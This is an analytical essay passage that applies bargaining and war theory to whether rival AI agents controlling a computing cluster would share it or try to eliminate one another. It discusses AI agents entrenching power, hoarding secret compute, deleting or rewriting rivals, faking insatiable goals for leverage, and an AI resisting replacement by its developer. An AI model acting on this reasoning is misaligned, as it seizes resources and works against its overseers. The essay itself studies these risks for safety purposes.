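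When ρ is above 92%, the agents can still share, but not equally. Suppose whoever holds power always gets the same share s. With ρ at 95%, the holder's discounted future consists of 7.63 periods in power and 2.37 out of it, so the holder will keep the agreement if 7.63√s + 2.37√(1 − s) ≥ 7.63. The smallest s that satisfies this is about 0.68. The table gives the smallest s for other values of ρ.

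| Holder's chance of keeping power each period | Most equal division that holds at δ = 0.9 (holder / other) |
|---|---|
| 92% or less | 50 / 50 |
| 95% | 68 / 32 |
| 97% | 83 / 17 |
| 99% | 97 / 3 |

In the last row, the weaker agent can expect to receive 3% of the pie for a hundred periods before it becomes the stronger one. Both agents are still practising reciprocity, but the arrangement closely resembles tribute from the weaker agent to the stronger.

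### Why turnover helps

Many economists expected the opposite result. Mancur Olson compared a "roving bandit", who takes everything and leaves, with a "stationary bandit", who stays and so has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing. His comparison suggests that secure rulers should behave better, because they expect to rule for longer.

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, showed that this reasoning can fail. In their model several groups produce goods, and the group in power decides who consumes them. They proved that the more likely a group is to keep power, the harder it is to sustain efficient sharing. A group that loses power still consumes, so the others can repay its earlier restraint, whereas Olson's argument assumes that a ruler who loses power can no longer be rewarded or punished. A group that expects to lose power therefore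 still has a stake in the future, and being likely to keep power mainly makes a breach more profitable. The 92% figure comes from applying their formula for a breach to two agents. If power strictly alternated, equal sharing would need a δ of only 0.414.

The evidence on real rulers is mixed. *Political Compromise*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2017), discusses a study by Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra of armed groups in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan rose, the groups tried to conquer more of the places that had it. Coltan is an ore that is hard to hide and so easy to tax, so this is what we would expect if the groups wanted to become stationary bandits, though Acemoglu points out that they may just have wanted to loot more. He also notes that dictators who ruled for a long time, such as Mobutu and Mugabe, were among the most kleptocratic.

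Frequent turnover makes sharing easier, but an agent that is already in power may not want it. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and his coauthors found that both parties prefer frequent turnover if they choose behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who will hold power first. Once they know, they may disagree. But an incumbent with a favourable deal can lose from more secure power, because its successor will be more secure too and must be given a larger share to keep it cooperating. Still, Acemoglu and his coauthors doubt that societies strongly tend to adopt rules that increase turnover.

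### Past strength and limits on power

In the full model of Dixit and colleagues, the strength of the party in power varies, and the terms of the compromise change over time. They found that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last took power. If it has, it keeps some of the benefit of that earlier strength.

This is again a matter of insurance. When a party becomes very strong, it will keep sharing only if it gets a better deal. With diminishing returns, a moderate increase that lasts is worth more to it than a large one that ends as soon as its strength declines. For example, 60% of the pie in each of two periods is worth 1.55 in total, while 80% followed by 40% is worth 1.53. The efficient agreement therefore spreads the concession over time. A brief technical lead could thus earn one of the two AI agents a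 larger share of the cluster long after the lead had shrunk.

Dixit and his coauthors also found that supermajority rules, which are supposed to limit what a party can do with power, can lead to less compromise. Adding a limit to the coin-toss example shows one way this might happen. Suppose a holder can never take more than 90% of the pie, so the other agent always gets at least 10%. The gain from breaking the agreement falls, because the holder gets √0.9 ≈ 0.95 instead of 1. But the punishment becomes much milder, because an agent out of power now gets √0.1 ≈ 0.32 instead of 0. Equal sharing now needs a δ of at least 0.76, up from 0.586.

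Partial safeguards can therefore undermine voluntary restraint. *Institutions and Political Restraint* (Invernizzi and Ting, 2024) reaches a related conclusion with a different model: if informal norms are strict enough, cooperation can be easier to sustain with fewer checks and balances. A guaranteed minimum still protects the weaker agent if the agreement fails, so these results are not a reason to do without one.

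### Agents that never have enough

All of this relied on the agents having diminishing returns. Now suppose both have insatiable goals, so a share x is worth x to them.

With even odds, sharing gives such an agent 0.5 every period. Breaking the agreement gives it 1 today and an average of 0.5 in every later period, so breaking it is better by 0.5 however patient the agent is (for any δ). This is because the punishment is to take turns at having everything, which an agent with an insatiable goal values as much as sharing.

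No other division of the pie works either. After a breach, the two agents' expected payoffs still add up to the whole pie in every period, so an agreement could leave one agent better off than a breach would only by leaving the other worse off. That other agent would break the agreement as soon as it came to power.

The result changes if conflict destroys something. Suppose that after a breach, a fraction c of the pie is lost every period to fighting, guarding and sabotage. Equal sharing then holds with even odds if

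δ ≥ 1/(1 + c).

If a fifth of the pie is lost, the agents need a δ of at least 0.83, and if half is lost, they need 0.67. In the model of Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, the pie shrinks because groups out of power stop producing once they expect the holder to take everything. AI agents that need each other's work might be in the same position. But the loss must be larger when the holder's power is more secure. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 11% is enough if power changes hands by coin toss, but the loss has to be about 31% if the holder has a 90% chance of keeping power.

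So uncertainty about future power supports restraint only if at least one of the agents has diminishing returns or if conflict is wasteful. Step 5 of the coexistence argument needs one of these as an extra premise, and defenders of the argument should say which they are relying on.

How patient agents must be depends on how strongly their returns diminish. If an agent values a share x at x^a, equal sharing with even odds requires δ ≥ 2(1 − 2^(−a)). This threshold is 0.586 for a = 0.5, as before, but 0.93 for a = 0.9, so mild diminishing returns help only very patient agents. The results of a tournament in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), where agents could see one another's strategies, also depended heavily on how much agents valued a share. In each encounter, one agent either took a prize worth 1 to it or shared, which was worth some smaller amount to both. When that amount was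 below 0.5, most agents ended up defecting. An agent with an insatiable goal values half the prize at 0.5, exactly on that boundary.

Now suppose only B is insatiable, while A has diminishing returns. With even odds and δ = 0.9, consider a deal that gives A the same share s every period, whoever holds power. A will accept this if √s ≥ 0.55, which means a share of at least 30%. B will accept it if 1 − s ≥ 0.55, so A can have at most 45%. A deal is possible because A wants insurance and B will provide it in return for a larger share. B therefore gets at least 55%, and perhaps as much as 70%. If agents can read each other's goals, this unfortunately gives them a reason to become insatiable, or at least to appear so.

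### Which kind of goal would an AI have?

People have diminishing returns to most resources, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests that this is a large part of why they rarely try to take over the world. The essay proposes training AIs to be the same. (An agent with diminishing returns is also averse to risk, since it would rather have a safe middling amount than gamble on having everything or nothing.)

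Forethought discusses deals between AIs and humans, but its example shows how much depends on the type of goal. If an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and is insatiable, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. If the AI instead values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which is almost at its maximum once w reaches a few hundred dollars, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise.

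AIs may not be like this. Many simple goals have no natural stopping point. If twice the steel makes twice the paperclips, an agent that only wants more paperclips has no reason to want the second tonne of steel less than the first. Rivalry could also make extra resources more valuable. An agent that expects a decisive contest later could rationally gamble for a little more computing power, even if its final goal were quite modest, because the extra power might determine who wins. Pressure to survive does not clearly favour caution either, since Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, found that it can push agents towards avoiding risks or seeking them, whatever their original goals.

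Developers may be able to influence this. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent with steeply diminishing returns and trained four open language models to behave as though such a description were always in their instructions. All four became more cautious in hypothetical choices about money, though the two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, the effect carried over strongly to choices about computing time and less strongly to choices about lives saved or another person's money.

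As a side effect, the training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This impatience lowers an agent's δ, possibly by more than diminishing returns lower the δ that sharing requires, so the training could make sharing less stable overall. Choices in a hypothetical scenario are also limited evidence of what a powerful agent would do with a real cluster. In comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, and claimed only that the chances are good enough to be worth trying.

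Even for an agent with diminishing returns, a lot depends on the size of the stakes. Forethought gives the example of an AI that is 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one above. It is nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, but it would still take a 51% chance of about $4 million over a 50% chance of the universe. Suppose it valued each period's income in this way. If the pie were worth $10 million a period, it would share equally with a rival at a δ of just 0.013. If the pie were worth $1,000, it would need a δ of 0.9998. So two such agents might keep the peace over continents while constantly cheating each other over small change. (Very strong risk aversion causes a different problem, as an agent that has it might prefer an almost certain theft of $10 to a less certain payment of $394.)

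My own calculations treat the agents' goals as fixed and known.

### Holding on to power

So far we have assumed that the agents cannot influence who holds power next. In reality, an agent that controls most of a computing cluster can use it to stay in control, for example by improving itself or restricting its rival's access. This entrenchment is probably the most serious problem for the argument if both agents survive.

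The two agents again have diminishing returns, δ = 0.9 and start with even odds, but now one of them can, while breaking the agreement, also raise its own chance of keeping power from 50% to 95% per period. Its rival's chance stays at 50%. The breach is now worth 9.24, compared with 7.07 for sharing, and any chance above about 75% would make it worthwhile. More patience doesn't solve this, because an agent with a 95% chance of keeping power will hold it about 91% of the time in the long run, which is worth more to it than a permanent half share at any δ. Acemoglu makes the same point in his lecture when he says that if rulers can manipulate things to stay in power, it is no longer good for them to be forward-looking.

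Entrenchment can also be wasteful. In *A Theory of Political Entrenchment*, Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni (2014) describe how a left-wing party may adopt policies that hurt its poorer supporters. This increases their need for redistribution, which only that party can credibly promise. Debt can also undermine compromise between parties. According to *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, stronger competition helps parties restrain their spending as long as the government can't change the situation its successor inherits. If the government can borrow, strong competition may make this compromise collapse.

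Diminishing returns don't necessarily prevent this, and may even encourage it. An agent can insure itself against losing power by sharing, but also by making itself harder to remove. In *Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi, 2024), political parties with diminishing returns to power move apart on policy, because loyal voters protect them from swings in popularity. Two AI agents might likewise build up secret reserves of computing power rather than rely on each other's restraint.

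*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) studies whether a ruler can agree not to entrench itself. The ruler divides some income with an opposition and occasionally has a chance to become more powerful. The opposition occasionally has a chance to fight, and the loser of a fight is eliminated. Factors such as geography and military technology limit how powerful the ruler could ever become. If this limit is extremely high or extremely low, the two can't share power. In between, there are agreements under which the ruler stops well short of the limit because the opposition would fight if the ruler went further.

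These agreements are fragile because, unless the limit is fairly low, there is also an equilibrium in which mutual suspicion leads to war, even though both sides could have kept the peace. Talking helps them avoid this, but it also makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint. This complicates Millidge's list of conditions, which counts good communication as an advantage.

Another option is to hand over power deliberately. *The Economic Origin of Power Alternation* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) models two parties that work to produce income. The incumbent decides how to divide the income and also pays to deal with threats to the regime. The opposition will keep working only if it trusts the incumbent to compensate it, and a series of crises makes this harder. The paper finds that cooperation can last only if power changes hands after such a series. A later version, presented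 at the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' *Models of Autocracy* (2026), applies the idea to the alternation of Whigs and Tories in England from 1688 to 1830. Turnover can therefore emerge from the need to cooperate, at least when the incumbent depends on the opposition's work. An AI that could run the whole cluster alone would have no such reason to step aside.

Handing over power is also risky. In another paper from the same session, Jack Paine points out that resources that help an opposition defend its share can also help it attack. A ruler may therefore choose to face a revolt now rather than strengthen a rival that cannot promise to leave it alone. Paine found that an opposition's strong defensive capabilities reduce some of these problems. For AI agents, the risk would depend largely on whether computing power is more useful for protecting a system or for breaking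 into one.

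## Two rivals when one can eliminate the other for good

When two agents took turns controlling a computing cluster, losing power was only a setback, because the weaker agent always survived and could expect to be the stronger one again. Now suppose the stronger agent can delete the weaker one or permanently cut it off from computing power. After such an attack, the loser can neither retaliate nor trade, so nobody is left to punish the attacker.

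A simple example shows how much this changes. The cluster again yields a pie of size 1 each period, and both agents have insatiable goals. Peace gives each agent half the pie. War lasts one period, in which neither agent gets anything, and the winner then has the whole pie forever. For an agent with a chance p of winning, peace is worth 0.5/(1 − δ) and war is worth pδ/(1 − δ). It attacks if

pδ > 0.5.

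If p is 60%, the agent attacks when δ is above 0.83. At δ = 0.7, peace is worth 1.67 and war 1.4. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 5 and war 5.4. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient agents cooperated because they cared about future punishment. Here, patience makes war more attractive because war trades a temporary loss for a permanent gain. A longer war requires more patience, but an agent with δ above about 0.96 will attack even if the war lasts five periods.

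Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, had laboratory subjects choose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict in which the loser was permanently eliminated. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a game played only once. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found a similar effect in a bargaining experiment where the players' strength changed over time.

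If the odds never changed, the agents could easily avoid this war. The agent with a 60% chance of winning could take 60% of the pie and leave the other 40%. Each would get what it could expect from war, without the damage from fighting. Unequal power is therefore not enough to cause a war between agents who understand their situation. War becomes harder to avoid when their relative power keeps changing.

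### Why patient rivals fight

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied this problem with competing firms. Each firm's financial strength is visible to the others and changes at random, partly depending on its profits. A firm that earns too little for too long may go bankrupt, and bankrupt firms never return. Any firm can start a price war and continue it until either it or all its rivals are gone, and stronger firms are more likely to survive.

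Real firms have done this. In the 1820s Cornelius Vanderbilt ran a steamboat line between New Jersey and Manhattan that at one point charged passengers nothing and gave them dinner. Its competitor had far fewer resources and eventually collapsed.

Wiseman's argument also works for two AI agents. Suppose an agent at its strongest would have a 70% chance of winning a war against a rival at its weakest.

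1. Either agent can start a war whenever it likes. If it is very patient, the temporary losses hardly matter, so war is worth roughly its chance of winning times the whole pie.
2. The agents' strength keeps changing, so if nobody attacks, each of them will eventually have a 70% chance of winning. A very patient agent can afford to wait for this.
3. Each agent will therefore accept a lasting peace only if it expects to get at least 0.7 of the pie on average.
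4. Together they need 1.4, but the pie is only 1, so no lasting peace can satisfy both.
5. An agent at its strongest knows that its position can only get worse, so it attacks.

Wiseman proved that under these conditions, in every equilibrium, sufficiently patient firms start a price war almost immediately and continue it until at most one firm remains. The last two firms can go bankrupt in the same period, leaving no survivor. The war could still take many periods to start, but very patient firms would consider that soon.

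This is a much bigger problem for the coexistence argument than the ordinary folk theorem, because here no peaceful equilibrium exists. The argument's fourth step is that no agent knows which of them will be strongest later. That uncertainty now undermines the argument's conclusion, because an agent that might be weak next year has a reason to eliminate its rival this year.

### Why the weaker agent cannot buy peace

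The weaker agent would willingly give up part of the pie to avoid a war. Suppose A is at its strongest today. A will hold back only if B offers it about 70% of the pie from now on, including in periods when B is stronger. B can promise this, but once B is at its strongest, it could get 70% by attacking, so it would no longer want to keep the promise. A foresees this and attacks now. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

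B can still offer A a large share for as long as A remains stronger. Whether this is enough depends on how long A's lead is likely to last. Suppose the stronger agent always has a 70% chance of winning, gets a share s while it is stronger, and has a chance ρ of still being stronger in the next period. It keeps the peace if

½ [1/(1 − δ) + (2s − 1)/(1 − δ(2ρ − 1))] ≥ 0.7δ/(1 − δ).

The table shows the smallest share that satisfies this at δ = 0.95.

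| Stronger agent's chance of staying stronger each period | Division needed to prevent an attack (stronger / weaker) |
|---|---|
| 90% | None: it attacks even if it can have everything |
| 95% | 98 / 2 |
| 97% | 85 / 15 |
| 99% | 73 / 27 |
| 100% | 67 / 33 |

When the loser can be eliminated, frequent changes of power make agents attack while they have the chance, which reverses the earlier result about turnover. Patience also makes them attack. If ρ is 90% and δ is 0.9, the stronger agent will accept 86% of the pie instead of attacking, but if δ is above about 0.92, no division will stop it from attacking.

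Wiseman gives a similar example in the *Supplement to "When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?"* (2017). Two firms with δ = 0.95 can't keep the peace by sharing profits equally, but they can if the stronger one gets 90% of the profits whenever their strengths differ. The larger share makes peace more profitable for the stronger firm and also helps it stay strong, because it cuts the firm's chance of weakening each period from 17% to 5%. The weaker firm is in effect paying to make its own recovery less likely, but it prefers this to a war.

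Wiseman also notes that firms could avoid a price war if they could commit to future prices. AI agents might be able to make such commitments if they can read one another's decision rules. B could adopt code that gives A 70% of the pie forever, even after B becomes stronger, and A could check the code before deciding whether to attack. But this would work only if B could not rewrite the code later, when it would have both the power and a strong reason to do so. The deal would also make a temporary advantage permanent, because A would get 70% forever for having been ahead when they agreed.

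Wiseman suspects that war would still break out if firms couldn't see how strong their rivals are. A firm near its own peak knows its rivals are probably not at theirs, so it can expect to have the advantage.

### What a survivor would lose

In the examples so far, the winner gets the same pie that the two agents used to share. Wiseman's exact condition also covers cases where a lone survivor earns less than the firms could earn together. It uses three quantities:

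- πM is the profit that a sole surviving firm earns each period.
- πC(n) is the most that n firms could earn between them by cooperating.
- α*(n) is the chance of winning that a firm can guarantee itself when it is at its strongest and its n − 1 rivals are at their weakest.

War is inevitable among sufficiently patient firms if, for every number of firms from two up to the number that started,

α*(n) πM > πC(n)/n.

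The left side is what a firm can expect from starting a war at the best possible time, and the right side is an equal share of what the firms could earn in peace.

For two agents and a 70% chance of winning, the condition holds unless the agents produce at least 1.4 times as much together as a survivor would alone. Equivalently, if war permanently wastes a fraction w of the pie, equal sharing is possible again when 0.7(1 − w) ≤ 0.5, so w must be at least about 29%. The minimum is about 17% for a 60% chance of winning and 44% for a 90% chance. If half the pie would disappear with the loser, even an agent certain to win has nothing to gain by attacking.

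To deter a sufficiently patient agent, the losses from a war have to be permanent. A year of ruin will not deter it if the winner ends up with an undamaged cluster.

Wiseman gives an example of two shops at opposite ends of a street, where each customer prefers the nearer one. The two shops together earn twice as much as one would alone, and if one closes, the other cannot profitably replace it, so neither has a reason to drive the other out. AI agents might be in this position if each could do valuable work that the other couldn't. Gains from trade, one of Millidge's conditions, could then determine whether an agent is worth keeping alive.

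Peace is also more likely if attacking is harder than defending, but perhaps by less than one would hope. In another of Wiseman's examples, two firms earn 50% more together than a survivor would alone, and a firm that starts a price war may weaken faster than its target. Even if it weakens ten times as fast, peace fails when there are at least 15 levels of financial strength, because a firm at the top level can outlast one at the bottom. Whether a defensive advantage is enough to keep the peace therefore depends on how far ahead an agent might get.

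Diminishing returns can also help sustain sharing. Wiseman's firms maximize expected profit, so they gamble as agents with insatiable goals would. Suppose instead that the agents value a share x at √x. A 70% chance of the whole pie is then worth 0.7, while half the pie for certain is worth 0.707. Even very patient agents can share equally, as long as neither ever has more than about a 71% chance of winning. But if the agents value a share at x^0.9, the limit is only 54%, so moderate diminishing returns offer little protection against a rival that occasionally gets far ahead.

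### Impatience and new rivals

Wiseman's result is about very patient firms, and less patient ones can sometimes coexist. In one example in the supplement, three firms share the monopoly profit. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a strong firm facing two weak ones could expect 33.28% of that profit by attacking, slightly less than the one-third it gets by sharing, so the firms can keep sharing. At δ = 0.95, it could expect 39.5% by attacking, and the sharing breaks down.

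Patience can also make cooperation easier, as it usually does. In another example, four firms can't cooperate at δ = 0.8 but can at δ = 0.82, because more patient firms care less about the quick profit from undercutting their rivals. So an increase in patience could help or hurt cooperation, depending on whether the agents are more tempted by a quick gain or by permanent control. The impatience that Dhoot and colleagues found as a side effect of their training might therefore make an agent less interested in eliminating its rivals.

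Rivals can also alternate between cooperating and fighting. The supplement describes two firms that cooperate when they are equally strong and fight when one is ahead. Their price wars last about nine periods on average, and 56% of them end with the weaker firm going bankrupt. The rest end when the stronger firm loses its advantage and the two start cooperating again. If both firms start out weak, one is eliminated after an average of 106 periods, compared with fewer than nine if they fight from the start.

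New entrants can make peace possible even among very patient firms, although they usually make it harder for firms to keep prices high. Wiseman points out that a firm that has eliminated all its rivals must face each newcomer alone, and a newcomer might reasonably risk a price war against one firm when it wouldn't risk one against several. Existing firms therefore have a reason to keep one another in business, and there is an equilibrium in which enough of them share the market indefinitely and threaten to attack any newcomer together. British shipping cartels did something like this around 1900, jointly cutting their prices when new competitors appeared, especially poorly funded ones.

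If developers kept launching powerful new AI agents, the existing ones might tolerate each other for the same reason. This would be a rather limited form of reciprocity, since the agents would treat each other well partly to keep everyone else out.

### Positions that are safe from attack

Other economists have found that cooperation can survive the threat of bankruptcy even between very patient firms. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, modelled two firms that can't save their profits, where any firm that makes a loss goes out of business. They call a pair of outputs "bankruptcy-free" if neither firm is making a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without bankrupting itself. They proved a version of the folk theorem, in which sufficiently patient firms can sustain any bankruptcy-free pair of outputs that gives each firm more than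 a certain minimum profit.

This result doesn't contradict Wiseman's, though it may seem to. In both models, a patient firm will ruin its rival if it can do so and survive. The models differ in whether the firms can ever be safe from each other. In Wiseman's model, a firm can always start a war that it has some chance of winning, and luck will eventually make that chance large. In the model of Beviá and colleagues, luck plays no part, and in some positions an attacker would certainly destroy itself too.

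Safe positions don't always exist. Suppose one firm can make any number of widgets for $4 each and the other for $5. The first can sell at $4.50 and still profit while ruining the second, so the two can never safely coexist. But if each firm's average cost rises as it produces more, a firm that produces little has a low average cost. To push the price below that cost, its rival would have to produce so much that its own average cost rose above the price. Each firm is then safe as long as both keep their output low enough. Ordinary competition can push their output above this limit, but in the paper's main example, the outputs that maximize their joint profit are always safe.

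Two AI agents might be in a safe position if they rely on the same power supply and neither can shut the other down without losing its own electricity. If one agent could do everything with fewer resources than the other and could easily expand, there might be no safe position.

The expected aftermath of an attack can also deter it. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda explain in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…* that three firms may leave one another alone if they expect the last two to compete ruthlessly, because eliminating one rival would leave the attacker in a worse position against the remaining rival.

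### Wars between states

Wiseman suggested applying the model to countries, whose military strength also changes over time. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, did this for any number of countries. They found that if the countries are sufficiently patient, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. When patience is limited, peace is easier to sustain if the countries are equally strong, or if something preserves any inequality between them. The number of countries has no consistent effect.

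Roughly equal power helps make AI agents behave well while it lasts, but two agents that are equal only on average, and keep overtaking each other, may therefore be in more danger than two agents with a stable difference in strength. Entrenchment undermined sharing when the loser always survived, but when one agent can eliminate the other, it can protect the weaker agent by giving the stronger one less reason to attack. The weaker agent may then survive with a small share, as in the bottom rows of the table.

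Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, asked why states so often arm and fight when the folk theorem suggests that patient ones could avoid it. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm in each period, then either divide a resource in proportion to their weapons or fight over it, which destroys some of it. The model assumes that states always find the best available equilibrium, which favors diplomacy. When neither state can eliminate the other, patient states can live in peace without weapons. Even if war destroys nothing, they need a δ of only 2/3.

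The paper then adds a randomly timed opportunity for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser permanently at a fixed cost. Very patient states still cooperate until this opportunity arises, but then they always fight. A high cost of elimination can deter moderately patient states, but sufficiently patient states will think any cost worth paying. They also arm very heavily for the decisive war. In the limit of perfect patience, the two states together spend half the resource on weapons, so each state's expected payoff is only a quarter of the resource, rather than the half it could have had by sharing peacefully.

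Somewhat less patient states can sometimes prevent the war by arming enough to deter an attack. But Caro-Burnett and colleagues found that deterrence can be so expensive that both states would do better on average by fighting once, after which the survivor would live in peace.

The result changes again if the loser can come back, as Napoleon did from Elba. Caro-Burnett and colleagues found that if an eliminated state has any fixed chance of returning each period, sufficiently patient states can again sustain peace without weapons. The winner's advantage is temporary, because the loser will eventually return with strong reason to punish the winner. Less patient states may still fight if eliminating a rival takes few resources and war is not too destructive, which can lead to repeated cycles of peace and war.

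### Eliminating software that can be copied

An AI agent might have copies of itself in many places, so destroying one data centre might not eliminate it. This could make AI agents much safer from each other than firms or states are. The American railroads of the 1880s are a precedent. Wiseman notes that when a railroad went bankrupt, the courts relieved it of most of its fixed costs and told it to cut prices to win more business. Driving a rival into bankruptcy therefore didn't get rid of it. When firms can't force each other out, the usual results about cooperation apply again.

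Adding backups to the earlier example shows how reliable they would need to be to deter an attack. Suppose the stronger agent has a 70% chance of winning and δ is 0.95. Equal sharing is worth 10 to it, while an attack is worth 13.3 if the loser never returns. Now suppose the loser has some chance each period of being restored at full strength, and the two agents then fight whenever both are present. The attack stops being worthwhile once this chance reaches about 10% per period, meaning the loser returns after ten periods on average. At δ = 0.99, about 6% is enough, because a more patient attacker cares more about the later wars.

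But a restored agent might be weaker than the winner, which could have spent those ten periods improving itself while the backup stayed the same. If the restored agent wins only one in ten of the later wars, then at δ = 0.95 its chance of returning has to be about 20% per period to deter the original attack.

A defeated agent might never return, even if it has backups. A backup cannot retaliate or trade unless it is running, which requires hardware, electricity and someone willing to run it. The winner may control all three. In these models, an agent counts as eliminated if there is no way to run its backups.

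Backups also deter an attack only if the attacker believes they exist. An agent that keeps its copies completely secret therefore gets no deterrence from them, while revealing where they are makes them easier to destroy. Ideally, the agent would prove that the copies exist without revealing their location. Alternatively, each agent could leave a copy with a neutral party that promises to restore whichever one disappears. But that party would have to be able to resist the winner, so the agents would again need something like Hobbes's sovereign.

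Copying also makes victory more valuable. A shop that drives out a competitor at the other end of the street can't easily serve that competitor's customers, but an AI agent might be able to copy itself onto the loser's hardware and take over its work within hours. The pie would then shrink very little, so the loss would be much less likely to reach the permanent 29% that could have kept the peace.

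If the loser had skills that the winner lacked, the winner might be able to keep those too. Around 1900, Southern Bell Telephone fought an independent competitor in Richmond, Virginia, through five years of heavy losses and then bought it for a third of its original asking price. An AI that captured a rival's backup might be able to do something similar by changing the rival's goals and putting it back to work. The rival's usefulness would then no longer be a reason to leave it alone.

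## An agent that expects to be overtaken

In Wiseman's model the agents' strength changed at random, so neither knew which would be ahead later. Suppose instead that both can see the change coming. A is stronger today, but B is about to open a huge data centre and will overtake A next period. A can attack now, while it would probably win, or wait and live alongside a stronger B. Political scientists call an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger a preventive war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

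### Why deals usually beat wars

The bargaining theory of war starts from the fact that fighting is destructive. Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1 per period. The winner of a war would take all of it, but war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period forever. If A has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 60% and 80% of the resource to war. Unequal power alone is no reason to fight, so the theory needs another explanation for why wars happen.

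Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main answers. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff about them. This problem largely doesn't arise in the coexistence argument, because its third step is the assumption that the agents understand each other well. The other answer is the commitment problem, which also kept the agents in Wiseman's model from making peace.

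Some disputes seem impossible to settle because only one side can have the thing in question. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't because the loser might refuse to accept the result.

### When today's promise won't last

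Suppose δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 70% now to 30% next period and stay there. If A attacks now, it gets 0.6 per period forever, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

If A waits, the most it can get today is the whole pie, worth 1. From next period on, B is the stronger side. Fearon assumes that the rising side makes the demands, so B will leave A only just enough to stop it from fighting. By then fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period to A, so A gets 0.2 per period. Peace is worth at most

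1 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8.

A therefore attacks. B would promise A 70% of the pie forever to avoid war, since B would then get 3 in total instead of 2. But B would have no reason to keep the promise next period, when it could get 0.6 per period by fighting and more by threatening to fight.

A attacks because it can see how bad its position is going to be, even though neither agent enjoys fighting. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept. A does not expect B to attack it later. Better mutual understanding would not help, because neither agent is mistaken about anything.

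A smaller fall in A's strength can also lead to war. If A's chance next period is p, peace is worth at most 1 + 9(p − 0.1) to A, which is less than 6 whenever p is below about 66%. A fall from 70% to 65% is therefore enough for war. At 68%, peace holds because B can give A 78% of the pie today and 58% from then on, which is worth 6 to A.

These figures assume that B sets the terms, but Powell found a limit that applies to any way of bargaining. Once B is stronger, it can always fight and get 6, so nobody can credibly promise A more than 10 − 6 = 4. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to A, which is still less than 6. The table shows both versions for a range of later odds.

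| A's chance of winning next period | Most A can get from peace if B sets the terms | Most A can get under any bargaining procedure | Result (war is worth 6 to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6.2 | 8.0 | Peace |
| 60% | 5.5 | 7.3 | Depends on the bargaining |
| 50% | 4.6 | 6.4 | Depends on the bargaining |
| 40% | 3.7 | 5.5 | War |
| 30% | 2.8 | 4.6 | War |

War is certain only if A's chance will fall below about 46%. If it will fall to between 46% and 66%, A's decision depends on how much bargaining power it expects to keep.

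Powell's general condition compares the size of the shift with what peace saves. Let M be what each side can secure by fighting from a given period on. Bargaining must fail if

δM_B(next) − M_B(now) > 1/(1 − δ) − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the right side is 10 − (6 + 2) = 2. Avoiding war would preserve 2 for the two agents, but power shifts by more than that, so the amount preserved is not enough to make up for what A is about to lose.

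### Other routes to the same problem

An advantage from striking first can work in the same way. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since an agent that talks instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In Fearon's model, if each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the disputed pie by going to war, no division of the pie will keep both from attacking once striking first rather than second raises an agent's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubted that states often face an advantage this large, but AI agents might if a surprise cyberattack could disable most of a rival's systems before it responded.

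The shift can also happen within one side. Powell describes a state with two factions, where the faction in power gets most of the state's income and is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war. Suppose it gets 80% of the income and has a 60% chance of winning, and winning would raise its chance of keeping power from 40% to 90%. Even if war destroys a fifth of everything, the faction prefers war unless the other state concedes at least 81% of the disputed territory, and the other state would rather fight than concede more than 68%. An AI system whose developer plans to replace it with a newer model might similarly favour a conflict that delays its replacement, even if the conflict is bad for the developer.

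A more basic objection is that this theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total victory for either side. If the loser survives and can still grow, the winner may face the same threat again. In their model, where a war is a series of battles, large and rapid shifts in power are necessary for war but not sufficient. A would gain less from attacking B if the attack only postponed B's rise. But an AI that won might take over the loser's hardware or rewrite its goals, so total victory could be more common among AIs than among states.

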